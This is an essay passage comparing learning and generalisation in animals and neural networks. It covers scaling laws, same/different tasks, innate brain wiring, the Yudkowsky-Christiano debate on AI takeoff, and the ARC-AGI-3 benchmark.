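Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the computation used in training, measured in days of running a machine that does a thousand trillion operations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. The other rows of the table extend the formula to larger models of the same kind.

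| Computation, compared with GPT-3 | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 18% |
| 10 | 1.55 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 29% |

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 10 per cent, so halving it would take nearly two million times as much computation. The curve must also flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Branwen was impressed by how regular the curve was. GPT-3's loss was close to what one would expect from the results of smaller models, and he saw no sign that the improvement was slowing.

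A language model's loss measures something different from an animal's score on new items. The loss is an average over all the text, most of which has little to do with any particular ability. Suppose predicting one token in a thousand depends on recognising whether two things are the same. A model that guesses gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and a model that has learned the relation gives it 0.99. Learning the relation lowers the loss by only 0.0007, while doubling GPT-3's computation would lower it by 0.057, about 80 times as much. A model could therefore lower its loss substantially without learning the relation, or learn the relation with little change in its loss.

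The test material also differs. Researchers usually measure a model's loss on unseen text from the same sort of source as its training text. This is closer to showing a pigeon new photographs of people than to switching a bee from colours to stripes. Sutskever pointed out in his talk that the standard for generalisation has risen. In older translation software, generalising meant coping with a sentence that was not word for word in the training data. He thought that language models generalise to unfamiliar kinds of problem to some degree, though not as well as people.

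GPT-3 gained an ability that resembles the learning sets of Harlow's monkeys. Given a few examples of a new task in its input, it could often handle further cases without any change to its weights. Nobody had built this ability in, and according to Branwen nobody had predicted in numbers when it would appear. Researchers could use the scaling law to predict the model's loss, but not what it would be able to do.

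### From memorising to generalising

Some networks show something close to the pigeons' set-size function. Branwen mentions CoinRun, a video game that can generate any number of levels. Networks trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others. When trained on thousands, they began to succeed at levels they had never played. Similarly, in Wright's 1988 experiment, only the pigeons trained on the larger set of pictures could match new ones.

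Branwen suggests that networks find the easy solution first. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a method of adding. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so a network that met only these could memorise them in less space than the method would take. There are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and memorising those would take more space than the method. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the same trade-off, but in their account a larger memory makes it possible to find the pattern, whereas in Branwen's a larger set of examples takes too much space to memorise.

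AI developers have usually enlarged the network and its training data together, so the improvement from one model to the next does not show how much came from size. Branwen himself was unsure whether GPT-2 lacked GPT-3's ability because it was too small or because it had trained on too little text. In the pigeon experiments, Wright, Katz and their colleagues increased the number of pictures while the bird's brain stayed the same. A comparison between pigeons and monkeys does involve different brains, but the animals also differ in many other ways.

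### Same and different in images

Image networks can sort photographs very well. One standard test has 1,000 categories, including more than 120 breeds of dog, and allows five guesses per photograph. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* gives a human error rate of 5.1 per cent, based on only one person. The first network to beat that had an error rate of 4.94 per cent, and by 2020 the best had reached about 1.2 per cent.

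According to the same 2021 review, relations such as "same" and "different" were much harder for these networks. Most were *convolutional* networks, which slide small filters across an image. One filter might respond to a vertical edge wherever it appears, and later layers combine edges into shapes. This works well for detecting which patterns an image contains, but judging whether two shapes match requires comparing them with each other. A filter that recognises a pair of identical stars doesn't help with a pair of shapes that is new to the network.

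The review expected *attention* to help. Attention is the main ingredient of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it compares each part of the input with the others. It turns each part into lists of numbers and calculates

$$q \cdot k = \sum_i q_i k_i$$

where $q$ comes from one part and $k$ from another. Ghirlanda and Enquist used the same sum to measure the overlap between two stimuli. In their model the animal compares a new colour with one it remembers. Attention compares two things that are both present, so a measure of how alike they are is available whatever the things happen to be.

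Later results support the prediction. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some transformers, already trained on large collections of other pictures, learned to judge "same" and "different" and applied the judgment almost perfectly to types of image that had not been used to teach it. Success depended on the type of network, its earlier training and the images used to teach the relation. Shapes without colour or texture worked best, presumably because they left the network with fewer shortcuts.

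So networks can learn this relation, but size alone doesn't explain their success. The result also doesn't show whether networks or pigeons are better at it, because the transformer had been trained on millions of photographs, while the pigeons started with eight. A fairer comparison would train new networks on the same growing sets of pictures that the pigeons saw. Researchers would also have to check for shortcuts, as MaBouDi and colleagues did with bees. The 2021 review found some flaw in every set of images then in use for testing relations.

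### What animals start with

A person who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 110 million in 15 years. Language models train on trillions of tokens, more than 10,000 times as much. Sutskever returned to this gap in November 2025, when he told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and a person to one who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He expected the second student to have the better career.

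One explanation is that animals do not start from nothing. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that animals are born with, which is a product of evolution rather than learning. *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2024) makes a similar argument using the honeybee. A bee can fly without practice, and after about 20 minutes of structured flights around the hive it can navigate. Its brain has separate regions for smell, vision and orientation, each with wiring suited to its task. One of them processes the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which the bee uses as a compass. A transformer starts with the same block repeated many times and has to learn regularities like this pattern from data.

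Marshall and Barron contrast the bee's brain, which they estimate has fewer than half a billion synapses, with a language model of 405 billion parameters. The comparison is a little unfair because the language model has to answer questions on subjects such as history, which bees don't. They also mention object-detection networks with only 10 to 80 million weights, fewer than their upper limit for the bee. Marshall has a stake in the matter because he is affiliated with Opteran, which bases its robot software on insect brains. Still, bees in the matching experiments transferred a rule after 60 trials, which is hard to explain unless much of what they needed was in place before training.

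Zador also pointed out how little of a brain's wiring the genes can specify. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry two bits of information, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. Take a brain with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 connections from each. Naming the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, and listing all of them would take

$$10^{11} \times 1{,}000 \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

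That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The gap is much smaller for a honeybee, whose DNA has roughly 230 million letters, or 460 million bits. Listing the targets of its half a billion synapses, at about 20 bits each, would take 10 billion bits, about 20 times what its genome can hold.

These figures are crude, because they treat every connection as arbitrary when many follow a common pattern. But they suggest that a bee's genes could specify its brain circuits in far more detail than our genes can specify ours. A very large brain has to rely more on repeating the same circuit, learning, or both. Zador's objection may therefore be strongest for small brains, while Cannell's general-purpose learner may better describe large ones. If so, enlarging a brain would also change how it acquires its abilities, and a bee's brain would be a poor small-scale model of a human's.

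Sutskever accepts that evolution may have prepared people well for seeing and moving. He doubts that this explains why people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, since both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He suspects that the human brain has a better way of learning. He told Patel that making models 100 times larger would change them but not transform everything. Three days after the interview came out, he added that enlarging current systems would keep improving them, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

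### From chimpanzee to human

People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. This difference led to people building cities, rather than just doing what chimpanzees do three times as well, while chimpanzees still live in forests much as they did before. The AI writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano accept these facts but disagree about what they imply for machines.

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that small improvements to a mind can have very large effects. His example was human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain over a few million years had enormous effects on the world. He therefore thinks that an AI system could quickly go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability, perhaps after one or two improvements that supply something earlier systems lacked.

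Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in their own surroundings, not for producing technology, and that being slightly better at inventing things may have helped them very little. An ability can improve very fast when selection first starts to favour it. AI developers, by contrast, can sell small improvements, so they have a reason to work on useful abilities from the beginning. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy, but gradually enough that world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

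The earlier formula for culture can illustrate both positions. With two inventions per generation, a community that passes on 50 per cent of its skills has 4 of them, one that passes on 80 per cent has 10, one that passes on 90 per cent has 20, and one that passes on 99 per cent has 200. Yudkowsky could point to the last step, where a small gain in copying multiplies the number of skills by ten. Christiano could answer that nothing was pushing chimpanzees to copy more faithfully, whereas a company that could sell a product with 10 skills would have paid to develop it long before anyone reached 200.

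The disagreement is about whether some important part of intelligence is nearly useless until it is complete. If so, developers would gain little from building half of it, and progress could look slow and then sudden. Human evolution cannot easily settle this, because it happened once and nobody knows how strongly natural selection favoured toolmaking at each stage. Cannell's view also raises the possibility that the sudden change in humans came from language and accumulated culture. In that case AI will not repeat it, because language models already learn from what people have written.

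### Unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how AI systems deal with unfamiliar tasks. Its small interactive games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

A high score on such games is evidence against Sutskever's remark about generalisation, at least for new puzzles. It does little to weaken his point about data, because a model has learned from vastly more material than any human player before its first game. He also warned Patel that developers tend to design training with well-known tests in mind, which can raise a score more than it improves the ability being tested.

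Comparing the scores of older and newer models is even less useful for measuring the effect of size, because developers have changed much more than the number of parameters since GPT-3. After training a model to predict text, they now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem at length and receives a score for its answer. To test the effect of size alone, researchers would train networks with the same design but different numbers of parameters on the same material, then test them all on the same unfamiliar games.
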